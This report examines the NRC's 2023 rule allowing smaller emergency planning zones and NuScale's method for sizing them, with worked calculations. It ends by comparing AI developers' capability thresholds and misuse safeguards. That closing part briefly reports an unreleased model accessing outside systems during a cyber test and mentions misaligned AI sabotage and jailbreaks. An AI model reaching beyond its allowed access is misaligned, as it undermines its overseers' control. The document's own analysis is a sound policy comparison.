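The NRC also gave reasons for the rule that it did not put a dollar value on. A rule makes the outcome more predictable for applicants, and it lets the public comment on the criteria, which is rarely possible with an exemption. The chance to comment is an advantage over the exemptions that gave NuScale some of its other relief.

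### Can a general disaster plan handle a radiological accident?

Few of the rule's critics objected to smaller zones as such. Baran (2023), in *Commissioner Baran's Comments on SECY-22-0001*, wrote that FEMA and state agencies were comfortable with design-specific zones of less than 10 miles. They objected to zones that stop at the site boundary because these, unlike even a 2-mile zone, require no FEMA involvement or dedicated planning.

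Without such planning, local responders would rely on an all-hazards plan, the general plan a state or county keeps for any disaster. According to Baran, FEMA did not think this would be adequate in a real nuclear accident. It warned that an "ad hoc approach" would make an uncoordinated response much more likely, and that without full exercises, local authorities would not have meaningfully demonstrated that they were prepared.

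New Jersey made a similar argument and said it was unwise to assume that a general plan could be scaled up for a radiological accident. The Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, which represents state radiation officials, feared that some local agencies would lack the necessary expertise.

In the final rule, the NRC replied that evacuating people, closing roads and warning the public are much the same in any emergency. Every state has an emergency management organisation, and national programmes have improved planning at all levels of government. States could still choose to plan for a radiological accident, and FEMA could help them. The NRC also noted that it requires no dedicated offsite plans for research reactors or separate spent fuel stores.

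The comparison with research reactors has limits. Those now running in the United States produce at most 20 MWt, compared with 160 MWt for one US600 module and 250 MWt for one US460 module. The ACRS also noted that new commercial designs have less operating experience behind them. FEMA's doubts about whether local agencies can manage without special preparation deserve particular weight, since FEMA evaluates those agencies.

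### Should the last layer depend on risk estimates?

In its November 2021 letter on the draft rule, the ACRS called emergency preparedness "the last line of defense" and recommended precaution against unforeseen events. This is the most serious objection to the rule. An applicant sizes the zone partly from estimates of how likely accidents are and how much radioactive material they would release. If those estimates are too low, perhaps because analysts missed a type of accident, the reactor is more dangerous than expected and its zone is too small, so one mistake weakens two layers of protection that are supposed to be independent.

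NuScale's history makes this more than a theoretical worry, since its 2019 estimate of core damage frequency left out boron dilution.

A simple model shows how an error in the source term affects the zone. Suppose that dose falls with distance r according to:

D(r) = D₀ · (r₀/r)^1.5

Here D₀ is the dose at a reference distance r₀. The radius at which the dose equals 1 rem is then:

r₁ = r₀ · (D₀ / 1 rem)^(2/3)

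If the release is k times larger than the applicant calculated, this radius grows by a factor of k^(2/3). The table is for a plant whose calculated radius is half a mile, which is also the distance to its fence. The exponent of 1.5 is illustrative, since the real figure depends on the weather and terrain.

| Actual release compared with the calculation | Radius at which the dose is 1 rem |
|---|---|
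| As calculated | 0.5 miles |
| 2 times larger | 0.8 miles |
| 5 times larger | 1.5 miles |
| 10 times larger | 2.3 miles |

A tenfold error would expose people up to 2.3 miles away to doses above the threshold, with no dedicated plan for them. They would still be well inside the older rule's 10-mile zone, which is fixed and so does not shrink when an applicant makes an optimistic assumption.

The ACRS recommended that the NRC publish the rule, but wanted FEMA to remain able to review emergency plans no matter where the zone ended. The staff rejected this in the NRC's *In Response to Draft Final Rule* (2021). They said that every plant would have to train outside responders and practise communicating with them, and that FEMA's review was unnecessary where nobody would need prompt protection planned in advance.

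This reply covers firefighters, police and ambulance crews who come to the plant, but it does not show that a county could evacuate a neighbourhood. It also depends on the calculation of who needs protection being right, and the committee wanted to guard against errors in that calculation.

A better answer for the NRC is that the 1978 task force behind the 10-mile zone also relied on accident probabilities, so the last layer was never wholly independent of risk estimates. Any zone also has to end somewhere, and if the chance of an unforeseen accident were enough to justify planning, no calculation could justify a smaller area, even for a tiny reactor. This supports letting the size vary, but it does not explain why the planned area outside the fence should be allowed to reach zero.

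Baran proposed a compromise: a commercial plant could have a site-boundary zone only if the NRC, FEMA and the host state all found in writing that the offsite response would be adequate at that site. This seems a sensible way to keep some protection against errors in the risk analysis, because bodies outside the NRC would have to check that local authorities could respond adequately. It would not require a 10-mile zone or a fixed minimum radius. But it would give the host state a veto, which could make licensing less predictable.

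The NRC did not adopt the proposal. The transcript of the NRC's *Affirmation Session* (2023) records that all four serving commissioners voted for the rule on 14 August. Baran, who had approved it only in part, was no longer on the Commission.

### Disputes over the wording, shared accidents, exercises and food

Baran also asked the staff to replace "and" with "or" in the test. The 2020 proposal used only the 1 rem threshold, and the staff later added the question about prompt protective measures. Dorman explained that this addition matched the reasoning of the 1978 report and the EPA's guidance. Baran welcomed it as a safeguard, but understood it to mean that a place would belong in the zone if it met either part of the test.

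The final rule kept "and", so a zone covers only the area that is both above 1 rem and in need of prompt measures. The second condition can therefore make a zone smaller than the dose test alone would, but not larger. "Or" would have had the opposite effect. The NRC reasoned that a zone exists to prepare for immediate action, and that a plant without one must still be able to recommend protection if an accident calls for it.

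New Jersey and Baran asked for the rule itself to cover accidents that affect several reactors at once. This matters for NuScale, whose modules share a pool and a building. The NRC left the subject mainly to its guidance, which tells applicants to consider accidents involving more than one module. An operator that adds modules beyond those already licensed must submit a new licence application and update the hazard analysis for the existing ones. This arrangement should work if reviewers apply the guidance strictly, but guidance is not binding, and an applicant may propose another method.

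The states wanted to keep the existing exercise requirements, including the offsite exercise every two years. New Jersey argued that without regular practice, delays and errors become more likely, and officials meet their counterparts for the first time in a crisis. The NRC answered that an operator's schedule should still give staff ample opportunity to demonstrate each emergency function, and that the agency would inspect the results. This answer is more convincing for the plant's own staff than for county officials, because the NRC does not supervise the officials.

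The NRC's case for dropping the ingestion zone was weaker. The agency cited national recalls of spinach in 2006, eggs in 2010 and a contaminated drug in 2012 as proof that authorities can remove dangerous products quickly without a planned zone. It kept these examples and its position after FEMA replied that in all three cases the products had already reached the public and caused numerous injuries and deaths. The recalls show that authorities can limit the harm after contamination spreads, but the rule requires applicants to describe how they would keep people from eating contaminated food at all.

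### Use of the rule so far

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) obtained similar relief before the rule existed. In 2019, the NRC issued an early site permit for TVA's Clinch River site in Tennessee, with exemptions that would allow either a site-boundary zone or a 2-mile zone if the reactor TVA eventually chose met the dose criteria.

The GE Vernova Hitachi reactor that TVA now plans to build would produce about 870 MWt, within the 2023 rule's limit for light-water reactors. So far it has only a construction permit. Before granting an operating licence, the NRC must find reasonable assurance that people would be protected in an emergency.

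No commercial small modular reactor in the United States appears to have reached that stage. Analysts can examine the rule's method for sizing a zone on paper, but they have no record yet of how a plant with a site-boundary zone performs in exercises or how well its neighbours would respond without dedicated plans.

### The 2026 proposal to include every reactor

In 2020, Baran had warned that the rule could lead to smaller zones for existing reactors, as Beyond Nuclear International noted. The licensing package that the NRC proposed on 1 July 2026 would do this. It would open § 50.160 to all reactors, including large ones already in operation, and change the zones as follows:

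- Most zones would have a radius of between 2 and 10 miles.
- Facilities below 300 MWt could have a site-boundary zone without extensive analysis.
- Any plant could ask for a case-by-case decision.
- The 50-mile ingestion zone would disappear for all reactors.

The NRC argues that decades of research have shown that the 1978 analysis was conservative. It also points out that evacuation is itself dangerous, so moving people as a precaution can do more harm than good if their dose would have been low. This is a strong reason not to evacuate a large area automatically, but a weaker reason not to prepare, because good plans and realistic estimates of evacuation times also help officials decide when people should stay at home.

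The agency compares its proposal with the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which recommend a precautionary zone of 1.9 to 3.1 miles for reactors above 1,000 MWt and 0.3 to 1.9 miles for those between 100 and 1,000 MWt. The IAEA's scheme also has a larger outer zone where authorities prepare for urgent protective action, so comparing only the precautionary distances makes the US proposal look closer to international practice than it is.

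The proposal would also change the meaning of the 1 rem figure. The NRC states that a plant can show that it needs no zone if doses would stay below this figure, and that the figure was never a limit on the dose outside a zone. Where doses could exceed 1 rem, the applicant would weigh likelihood, timing and the need for prompt action. The agency justifies this flexibility by noting that for doses below 25 rem, normal variation in the calculations can shift the result by kilometres, which may be more than the radius of a small zone.

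That is a fair criticism of drawing a precise line at 1 rem, but it is also a reason to doubt a site-boundary zone. If the calculation can't reliably distinguish half a mile from 2 miles, it also can't show with confidence that the hazard ends at the site boundary. Draft guidance issued with the proposal would tell applicants how to account for this uncertainty and clarify how to consider attacks and severe earthquakes.

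The 300 MWt threshold partly avoids relying on an applicant's risk estimates. A reactor's power limits how much radioactive material it can contain, and an applicant is much less likely to be wrong about power than about how often a new valve fails. But the NRC supports the threshold with analyses suggesting a very low risk of *acute* doses outside the site, meaning doses high enough to cause early illness, which are far above 1 rem. A reactor could therefore qualify even if an accident might expose its neighbours to more than 1 rem, the dose at which a zone becomes a possibility under the 2023 rule.

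The proposal bases its 300 MWt threshold on a facility's authorised power level, which could mean the power of each module or of the whole plant. One NuScale module of either design is below the threshold, but a full six-module US460 plant produces 1,500 MWt. The 2020 proposal had a similar ambiguity in its 1,000 MWt limit, and the NRC's final rule applied that limit to each module. Doing the same here would give a six-module plant a site-boundary zone by default, although an earthquake could affect every module at once.

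Applicants would no longer submit the response plans of state and local governments, but would have to coordinate with those governments and describe how they had done so. The NRC would not ask FEMA to judge the extent of that coordination. An existing plant that wanted to change its zone, however, would need the agreement of the state, local and tribal authorities before it applied. This would give the neighbours of operating reactors more say than the 2023 rule gives the neighbours of a new one.

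Until the NRC finalizes the proposal, large light-water reactors keep their 10-mile zones unless the NRC grants an exemption, and an applicant who wants a site-boundary zone for a small reactor under § 50.160 must still support it with a calculation for that design and site.

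## Calculating the emergency planning zone for a NuScale plant

NuScale proposed a method for this calculation in December 2015, eight years before the 2023 rule took effect. The method relied on the older rules' allowance for case-by-case zones. The final version is NuScale Power's *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* (2022), Revision 3 of report TR-0915-17772.

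Each applicant must calculate the zone from its own design and site data, since the report provides a method and does not set a zone for any plant. The zone can end at the site boundary or beyond it. The method covers NuScale designs with up to 12 modules in a below-ground pool, safety systems that need no power or operators for 72 hours, and structures designed for ground acceleration of 0.5 g. Variations with these features also qualify, probably including the US460. The applicant also needs an acceptable probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that covers every type of hazard and every operating mode, including shutdown.

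The applicant then works through these steps:

1. List all the accident sequences in the PRA.
2. Drop the sequences that are too rare, using a separate test for earthquakes.
3. Check whether the remaining accidents could damage several modules.
4. Sort them by whether the containment holds.
5. Calculate the source term for each one, and add a standard release that every applicant must include.
6. Calculate the dose at each distance, using the site's weather.
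7. Find the distance at which each accident meets the dose limit for its class.
8. Take the largest of these distances, or the site boundary if that is farther out.

### Which accident sequences count

An accident sequence begins with an event such as a pipe break and specifies which safety systems then work and which fail. For sequences that do not begin with an earthquake, the applicant compares each sequence's estimated core damage frequency with two thresholds.

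| Estimated frequency per module per year | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ or more | Keep |
| Between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ | Keep only if the 95th percentile is 10⁻⁷ or more |
| 10⁻⁸ or less | Drop |

Analysts think the true frequency has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding the 95th percentile estimate. When estimating frequencies, they may count on operators following the emergency procedures, but not on improvised measures later in a severe accident, because the chance that those measures succeed is hard to estimate.

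NuScale chose 10⁻⁷ because it matches the range of accident frequencies behind the original 10-mile zone. It also argued that the threshold is cautious, since many accidents that damage the core release little radioactive material. The company compared the threshold with the NRC's goal of fewer than one large release in a million years, although that goal applies to all accidents combined and the threshold applies to each sequence separately. An applicant would therefore exclude fifty sequences at 8 × 10⁻⁹ each, even though they add up to 4 × 10⁻⁷. The method limits this problem by defining sequences at the level of whole systems, so an analyst can't split one into many by listing each faulty component separately.

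The thresholds could exclude nearly every NuScale accident sequence from the calculation. The company's 2019 estimate of total core damage frequency was 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so every sequence in it was less than one-thirtieth of the lower threshold. Lu's lowest estimate for boron dilution, 3.3 × 10⁻⁷, would be above the upper threshold if it came from a single sequence. The choice between these estimates would therefore determine whether a boron accident affected the zone.

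The applicant must also consider hazards outside the usual core damage sequences, such as dropping part of a module during refuelling. It can leave out the spent fuel pool if the water would take more than 10 hours to boil away, the stored fuel cannot restart a chain reaction, and operators can detect and make up leaks. NuScale calculated that boiling the pool down to the wall around the spent fuel would take several months, even with 12 modules heating it. The applicant can leave out sabotage and aircraft crashes if the plant meets the NRC's separate rules on them.

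### Earthquakes

The ACRS expected earthquakes to dominate NuScale's risk, so the seismic test matters most. It is also the hardest part for outsiders to check, because NuScale withheld the threshold as commercially sensitive.

An earlier threshold is public. In Revision 2, from August 2020, NuScale proposed ignoring external events that occur less than once in 100,000 years. The NRC staff objected that NuScale was applying this limit to the frequency of the event, not of the resulting core damage. Suppose an earthquake strong enough to threaten the plant has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per year and a 10 percent chance of damaging a core. The core damage frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, five times the threshold for other accidents, but NuScale would have excluded the earthquake at the start.

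NuScale replied that extreme catastrophes were not an appropriate basis for emergency planning. This argument has some merit, since an earthquake that could wreck a NuScale plant would also block roads and overwhelm local services, and a radiological plan might not help much. But the earthquake would also make an evacuation harder to improvise, which is a reason to plan one in advance.

The staff rejected the 10⁻⁵ threshold because it did not preserve the mix of accidents behind the 10-mile zone, which included large releases. They used a "risk gap" approach to judge its confidential replacement. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report, TR-0915-17772* (2022), they also limited where an applicant can use it. The earthquake shaking expected at the site must be within the range NuScale designed for, and the plant as a whole must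 be as resistant to earthquakes as NuScale assumed. The applicant must show that both conditions are met when it applies and again before loading fuel into the finished plant.

These conditions are sensible because the threshold depends on the strength of a building that doesn't exist yet. They also mean that a company could find a site with few neighbours and good weather but be unable to use the method because the earthquake hazard there is too high.

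### Accidents in several modules

Once a sequence has passed the test for a single module, the applicant checks whether its cause could spread to other modules, disable their safety systems, or disable something the modules share. This check includes common-cause failures, such as valves in several modules sticking for the same reason, but not unrelated failures that happen to coincide.

The applicant then estimates the frequency of the multi-module accident and again compares it with 10⁻⁷. The applicant does not make this second comparison for earthquakes that passed the seismic test, so the dose calculation always includes their effects on several modules.

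The order of these steps creates a weakness for other hazards. A hypothetical flood or fire that damaged six modules at once, with an estimated frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁹, could release several times as much as an accident in one module. But the applicant would drop it in the single-module test and never assess the other modules. A threshold that fell as the number of affected modules rose would avoid this.

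### From the release to a dose

For every accident that remains, the applicant calculates the source term. NuScale recommends MELCOR, a program from Sandia National Laboratories that simulates how fuel overheats and where the material from it goes. If the containment holds, the applicant assumes it leaks at the highest rate its operating limits allow. The calculation may account for material that settles on pipe walls or stays in the pool and the reactor building, and for anything operators do to reduce the release.

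The standard release from step 5 allows none of this help outside the containment. It represents a damaged core inside an intact containment, and the applicant must include it even if the PRA suggests that such an accident will practically never happen. This safeguard is valuable because it gives the zone a minimum basis that doesn't depend on any frequency estimate.

A second Sandia program, MACCS, then calculates how the wind spreads the material. The applicant should use five years of weather records from the site, or at least three, and must use the year that gives the highest dose. The program simulates a release starting at each hour of that year. NuScale Power's *Emergency Planning Zone (EPZ), Licensing Topical Report (LTR), ACRS Subcommittee Meeting* (2022) describes the hypothetical person receiving the dose as standing outdoors in the direction of greatest exposure and never sheltering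 or leaving.

Within about 500 metres of the plant, air swirling around the buildings makes the dose hard to predict. The applicant must either use a model that the NRC accepts for this purpose or check the results against one. This requirement would be a minor detail for most reactors, but it matters for a site-boundary zone, which may lie entirely within that distance.

### The dose limits

| Class of accident | Dose limit at the edge of the zone | Exposure counted |
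|---|---|---|
| Standard design-basis release | 1 rem averaged over the weather, and 5 rem in 95th-percentile weather | 96 hours |
| Less severe: the containment holds | The same | 96 hours |
| More severe: the containment fails or the release bypasses it | 200 rem acute dose to the red bone marrow | 24 hours, with a longer allowance for inhaled material |

The 5 rem limit matters only if bad weather makes the dose more than five times the average. If analysts can't tell whether the containment would hold, they must test both versions of the accident.

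The 200 rem limit for more severe accidents is surprisingly high, since early radiation injury begins at roughly that dose. An accident that breached the containment and gave people at the fence 50 rem would not enlarge the zone, even though one that gave them 3 rem through a leaking but intact containment would. NuScale withheld the exact formula for applying the 200 rem limit, but its numerical example gives a distance of about 0.03 miles, or 50 metres.

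NuScale took this split from the 1978 report that was the basis for the 10-mile zone. That report also used 200 rem for the worst accidents. The zone was not expected to contain every dose above 1 rem, because officials could extend the response outwards from an area that already had sirens, routes and trained staff. That reasoning is much weaker for a zone that ends at the fence, because there may be no dedicated offsite plan to extend. An applicant who uses the method under the 2023 rule should also expect questions about the 200 rem limit, because that rule's dose test uses only 1 rem.

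If no accident with a failed containment is likely enough to pass the frequency tests, the applicant does not have to analyse one. The size of the zone could then depend entirely on leakage from intact containments.

### Uncertainty and defence in depth

To study uncertainty in the release and dose, the applicant simulates the most frequent accident of each severity many times with different inputs. It then identifies the inputs that explain more than 5 percent of the variation captured by the statistical analysis. For each of these, it must either justify the value it used with experiments, physical limits or design details, or choose a better value and repeat the calculation.

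This helps find badly chosen inputs but does not add a safety margin. If the applicant can justify its best estimates, the zone based on them stands, even if people outside it would receive more than 1 rem in some runs. NuScale defended this by saying arbitrary margins hide useful information. The analysis also starts with the most frequent accidents, which may not be the ones that determine the zone.

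The review of defence in depth is qualitative. The applicant describes how the plant satisfies five levels of protection from an international guide and seven factors from NRC guidance, including protection against common-cause failures and human error. The fifth level is reducing the harm from a large release, which is the purpose of emergency planning. A reviewer should therefore ask what would provide this protection beyond the site boundary if the planning zone ends there. NuScale answers that the site's emergency plan gives officials a base for a wider response.

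### What changed between 2015 and 2022

The first version, NuScale Power's *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* (2015), covered a plant with twelve 50 MWe modules. In Revision 2, the company tried to extend the method to all advanced reactors. The NRC staff pointed out that core damage frequency means little for some designs not cooled by water, and that some of them have no traditional containment, so the method couldn't sort their accidents by whether containment held. NuScale Power (2021) responded by limiting the method to small light-water reactors, and Revision 3 narrowed it again to NuScale's own designs.

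*Summary of a Public Meeting with NuScale Power, LLC* (Schiller, 2021) records the main disputes besides the earthquake threshold. NRC staff objected that NuScale compared frequencies with a threshold without considering how uncertain those frequencies were. NuScale said that an earlier version had included such a check, but that the NRC had asked the company to remove it because the review of defence in depth was supposed to cover the problem. The company offered to restore the check, and Revision 3 contains the 95th percentile test.

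The staff also wanted an applicant to show that the total risk from all hazards, including earthquakes, met the NRC's goal for large releases. NuScale answered that the size of a planning zone does not change how often accidents happen. That is true, but the total would still have been a useful check, because the method in Revision 3 examines accident sequences one at a time and does not add them up.

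Two members of the public criticised the method at the same meeting. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the proposal "very dangerous" and said he saw no logical process for choosing the accidents. Sarah Fields of Uranium Watch said it was premature to reduce the zone before anyone had verified the models and assumptions behind the design.

By February 2022, one set of questions remained. The staff had offered four ways to resolve it, and NuScale proposed a modified version of the third. Schiller (2022) reported in *NuScale Topical Report "Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure"* that the staff wanted to see an example calculation before accepting the proposal. NuScale submitted Revision 3 that June.

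### The committee's conclusions

On 19 October 2022, the ACRS concluded that the method was technically adequate for a NuScale plant and recommended that the staff issue their safety evaluation, which approved the method subject to eight conditions. The NRC's *NuScale EPZ LTR, TR-0915-17772, Revision 3, -A Version Verification* (2022), released on 22 November, concerns the accepted version of the report.

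The ACRS praised the staff for combining risk estimates with consequences, uncertainty and defence in depth, and wanted later guidance to preserve what they had learned. It also expected them to examine the PRA and MELCOR results rigorously when a company first uses the method. It reminded them that several items that might affect risk were unfinished when the NRC approved NuScale's design, and asked for an evaluation of their possible effect. The committee plans to review the first application itself.

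The committee also commented that in very small zones, within a mile of the plant, the timing and chemical form of a release, or the airflow around buildings, may affect the dose more than distance does. It warned that engineering judgement might have to replace some calculations for other types of reactor, because they have little operating experience and no sound estimates of how often severe accidents happen.

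### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a plant's fence is 400 metres from the reactor. The worst accident that passes the frequency tests, called A here, leaves the containment intact and gives a person at the fence an average dose of 0.6 rem over 96 hours. If the dose falls with distance to the power of −1.5, it equals 1 rem at:

r = 400 × (0.6 ÷ 1)^(2/3) ≈ 285 metres

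This distance is inside the fence, so the zone ends at the site boundary. If the same reactor were on a smaller site with its fence at 250 metres, the zone would have to extend beyond the fence.

If the release is five times larger, the dose at the fence is 3 rem and the distance becomes:

r = 400 × (3 ÷ 1)^(2/3) ≈ 830 metres

The zone would now include about 1.7 square kilometres outside the fence. It would begin to extend beyond the site if the release were only 1.7 times larger than calculated. A US460 module produces 1.56 times as much heat as a US600 module. If the release rose in proportion, the distance would be about 383 metres, which is still 17 metres inside the site boundary.

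Suppose accident A is calculated correctly, but the PRA also contains a rarer accident, B, that leaves the containment intact too and has a larger release. Whether the zone extends beyond the site then depends only on whether B passes the frequency test. The table assumes the uncertainty in B's frequency is lognormal, a skewed distribution that analysts often use for failure rates, with a 95th percentile 10 times the median.

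| Estimated frequency of B per module per year | 95th percentile | Is B kept? | Radius of the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Not needed | Yes | 830 m |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes | 830 m |
| 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | Yes | 830 m |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | No | 400 m (the fence) |
| 5 × 10⁻⁹ | Not needed | No | 400 m (the fence) |

NuScale told the ACRS that the 95th percentile test ensures applicants catch "cliff-edge sequences", meaning those close enough to the threshold for a small error to matter. In this example, the test only shifts the point at which a small error matters. Lowering the estimate from 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁸ still moves the boundary from 830 metres to the fence. Analysts could easily disagree by that much about how often a new type of valve suffers common-cause failures.

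Greater uncertainty does not make the test much stricter either. If the distribution is lognormal with standard deviation σ on a logarithmic scale, then:

95th percentile ÷ mean = exp(1.645σ − σ²/2)

This ratio never exceeds about 3.9, however large σ becomes. The estimate that an applicant compares with the threshold is approximately the mean, so a sequence with an estimate below about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ always fails the test, even if analysts know almost nothing about its true frequency.

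A reviewer can deal with this by asking for the doses from the largest releases just below the threshold. Their exact frequencies don't matter if including them would barely move the zone's boundary. But if one of them would extend the zone past the site fence, the applicant should have to justify its frequency as carefully as any dose in the calculation.

### Use of the method so far

No site appears to have received approval for a zone calculated by this method. World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning* reported NuScale's claim that a site-boundary zone was achievable at a "wide range of potential plant sites". The company expected this to cut planning costs and allow factories that use the reactor's heat to be built closer to it. NuScale's first US plant was planned for Idaho but has since been cancelled.

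The closest case is TVA's Clinch River site. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, reports in *NRC Staff Agrees Small Modular Reactors Won't Need Large-Scale Emergency Zones* that a 2018 NRC audit found that a plant based on NuScale's design would meet the conditions for a site-boundary zone there. The finding relied on TVA's own method, and TVA has since chosen a different reactor for the site.

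## How AI safeguards already vary with a model's capabilities

AI developers already have something like regulatory relief. The leading companies publish frameworks that call for stronger downstream safeguards once a model could help cause severe harm, so a less capable model can be released with fewer. NuScale had to persuade the NRC, but an AI developer usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the results itself.

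### Thresholds for biological and cyber misuse

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

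At CB-1, Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users only, simulated attacks, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security for the model's weights. In a 2024 plan that still appears on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described the safeguards on use as defence in depth, with four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards). All four apply to people using the model through a service that Anthropic controls. They would not stop a thief who had copied the weights, so the weights need their own security.

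For CB-2, Anthropic plans to extend the same protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the most likely threats early. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not, arguing that those with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development.

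Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber misuse, although the company puts strong cyber safeguards on its most capable models. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the policy how weak a model's hacking skills would have to be for Anthropic to drop those safeguards.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks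 that now limit large-scale attacks, and Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes further measures. According to version 3.0 of the framework, the company sets these levels by tracing the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identifying the minimum capabilities each would need. The misuse levels cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some mitigations before a model reaches a critical level.

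| Developer | Biological threshold | Cyber threshold | What crossing it triggers | Evidence that a model is below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significant help with known weapons. CB-2: replaces scarce experts on new ones | None in the policy | Classifiers, vetted access, monitoring and security for the weights | Capability tests and a written argument |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Sufficient safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Capability tests and the advice of an internal group |
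| Google DeepMind | Enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale | The same, for high-impact cyberattacks | Limits on misuse and a recommended level of security | Early-warning tests and a wider risk assessment |

### Showing that a model is below a threshold

Unlike the NRC's benchmark for core damage, none of these thresholds is a number that an outsider could check. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its test results, other evidence and reasoning.

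The tests of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, show how much judgement this takes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific tasks. In a scenario involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In another involving rare earths, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5 in an earlier test.

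On the other hand, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what higher score would have changed the conclusion. The complaint is fair, because a developer that doesn't set that score beforehand can decide after every modest improvement that the model is still below the threshold.

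A model below a threshold may still be dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that the earlier Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

When the evidence is unclear, developers sometimes assume that the model has the capability. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed CB-1. OpenAI had rated its previous models High for cyber capability, but after testing another model, it announced that it could not rule out Critical. This approach rightly requires a developer that wants to use fewer safeguards to show that the others are unnecessary. It also makes relief harder to justify as models improve, even if nobody has shown that the models are dangerous.

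OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 19 August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting its safety rules. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test, and OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards.

The companies' reviews are much less independent than the NRC's. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Its policy requires an outside review only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Anthropic thinks third parties should eventually decide which safety arguments are good enough.

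### Credit for how a developer built the model

None of the three frameworks appears to offer lighter safeguards against biological or cyber misuse based on how a developer built a model. Suppose two models get the same low scores on biology tests, but only one developer removed dangerous material from the training data. Both models fall below the threshold and get the same relief. If the filtered model scores above the threshold, it gets no relief for the filtering.

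Anthropic comes closest to an exception in its treatment of sabotage by a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. It accepts that an early safety case may "rely heavily on capability limitations", but a developer would still demonstrate those limitations mainly by testing.

This emphasis on tests is understandable because a training record shows what a developer tried to leave out, but a model may still learn the omitted material from scattered sources or work it out. The NRC similarly held that NuScale's valves needed tests as well as good drawings.

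But tests can also miss skills that a model has. A model may fail because the testers gave it poor tools or instructions, and a determined attacker may get better results later. Evidence about how the model was trained would help because it is likely to be wrong for different reasons. A low score is more convincing if the developer can also explain why the model never learned the skill, since otherwise the score may mostly reflect flaws in the test.

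### Lighter duties under the EU Code of Practice

The European Union offers developers a different kind of relief for some models. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, which they can show they meet by following a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out the safety and security part of that code, which applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs the code can do less work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

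The reference model must normally have completed the code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, although a model already on the market when the code appeared can also qualify. The developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison, and must have no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for each risk:

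1. The developer does not foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error.
3. The developer knows of no difference in design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk, and has no other reason to think the risk is greater.

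According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer must have independent evaluators test a model unless the model qualifies or the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator. *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the developer of a qualifying model may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic releasing its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company showed that Opus was safe and applied similar safeguards to the two smaller models, it would have very little extra work to do for them.

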